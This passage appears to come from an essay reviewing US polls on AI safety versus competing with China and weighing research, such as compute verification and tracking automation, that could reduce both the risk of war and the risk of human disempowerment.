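Several American polls have asked people to weigh speed against caution in AI development. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option, as Balara describes it, did not mention that America might fall behind, so respondents may have seen no drawback to choosing it.

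Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 whether they preferred stricter AI rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats. Swartz gives no percentages for the choice, so the size of the majority is unclear. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

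A June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, gave 1,040 Americans a different choice. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50 per cent wanted America to use its advantage to enforce safety limits and tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 per cent wanted America to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the more popular option depended on America being able to restrain China too, so choosing it did not mean letting China win.

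None of these polls made people choose between beating China and protecting jobs. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents rated protecting workers "extremely" or "very" important as a goal for government policy on AI, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. People could rate both goals highly, so the ratings don't show that they would choose jobs over a lead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents held that view, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

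CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which Americans wanted AI to slow down but most also thought America had to develop it faster than China. Both are possible if America slows down but keeps its lead, or if China slows down too. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

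People's answers may also rest on a mistaken view of who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. It found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought America was. Somebody who believes China is winning might choose differently after learning that American models have a measured lead of several months. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not at all important.

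Experts appear more worried about conflict, but the survey that suggests this asked only about 2026. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts which risk was "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Economic confrontation between states came first with 18 per cent, followed by armed conflict between states, according to Alfapress' *The biggest risks facing the world in 2026*. A question about the next year favours dangers that could strike at any time, so an expert who thought obsolescence was the greatest danger of the 2030s would have had no reason to choose it.

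Surveys are useful evidence of what people value and what a government could persuade them to accept. They are much less useful for deciding where an extra $1 billion would do the most good, because respondents have no special knowledge of how much the money would reduce either risk.

### Research that would help with both

Verification could help with both risks, because an agreement to slow the AI race is safer to sign if inspectors can catch cheating. Engineers could look for ways to confirm how much computing power a data centre uses to train new models without exposing its owner's secrets. To protect jobs as well, inspectors would need to estimate how much computing power and how many robots each country uses to replace workers, which is harder and has much less military value.

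Measuring automation is probably the cheaper place to start. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people and AI have in the economy, culture and politics, and deciding in advance what would count as a warning sign. Even simple measures need care, as shown by the change in the Census Bureau's question about firms' use of AI. If a survey ran in both America and China and kept the same wording for ten years, officials would learn whether people were losing work and whether the other country was really automating faster.

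Such figures could slow a race that began from an exaggerated fear, but they could also start one if they showed that a country was further behind than its leaders had thought. It would be sensible to agree on how to publish and discuss the figures before collecting them.

Experts who understand both international politics and advanced AI are also scarce, and Clare thinks they are "sorely needed". One of them might study how much automation a country needs to deter an attack, which would help governments decide which jobs they could protect without weakening their defences.

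Other research mostly helps with one of the two risks. Better crisis communication and safer control of nuclear weapons would make war less likely or less deadly, but would do little for workers displaced by AI. Trials of capital accounts, or of AI delegates that represent ordinary people's interests, could help prevent obsolescence or disempowerment even if America and China were close allies. Research that makes robots cheaper could strengthen a country against its rival while making its workers easier to replace, so funders who care about both risks should be most cautious about it.
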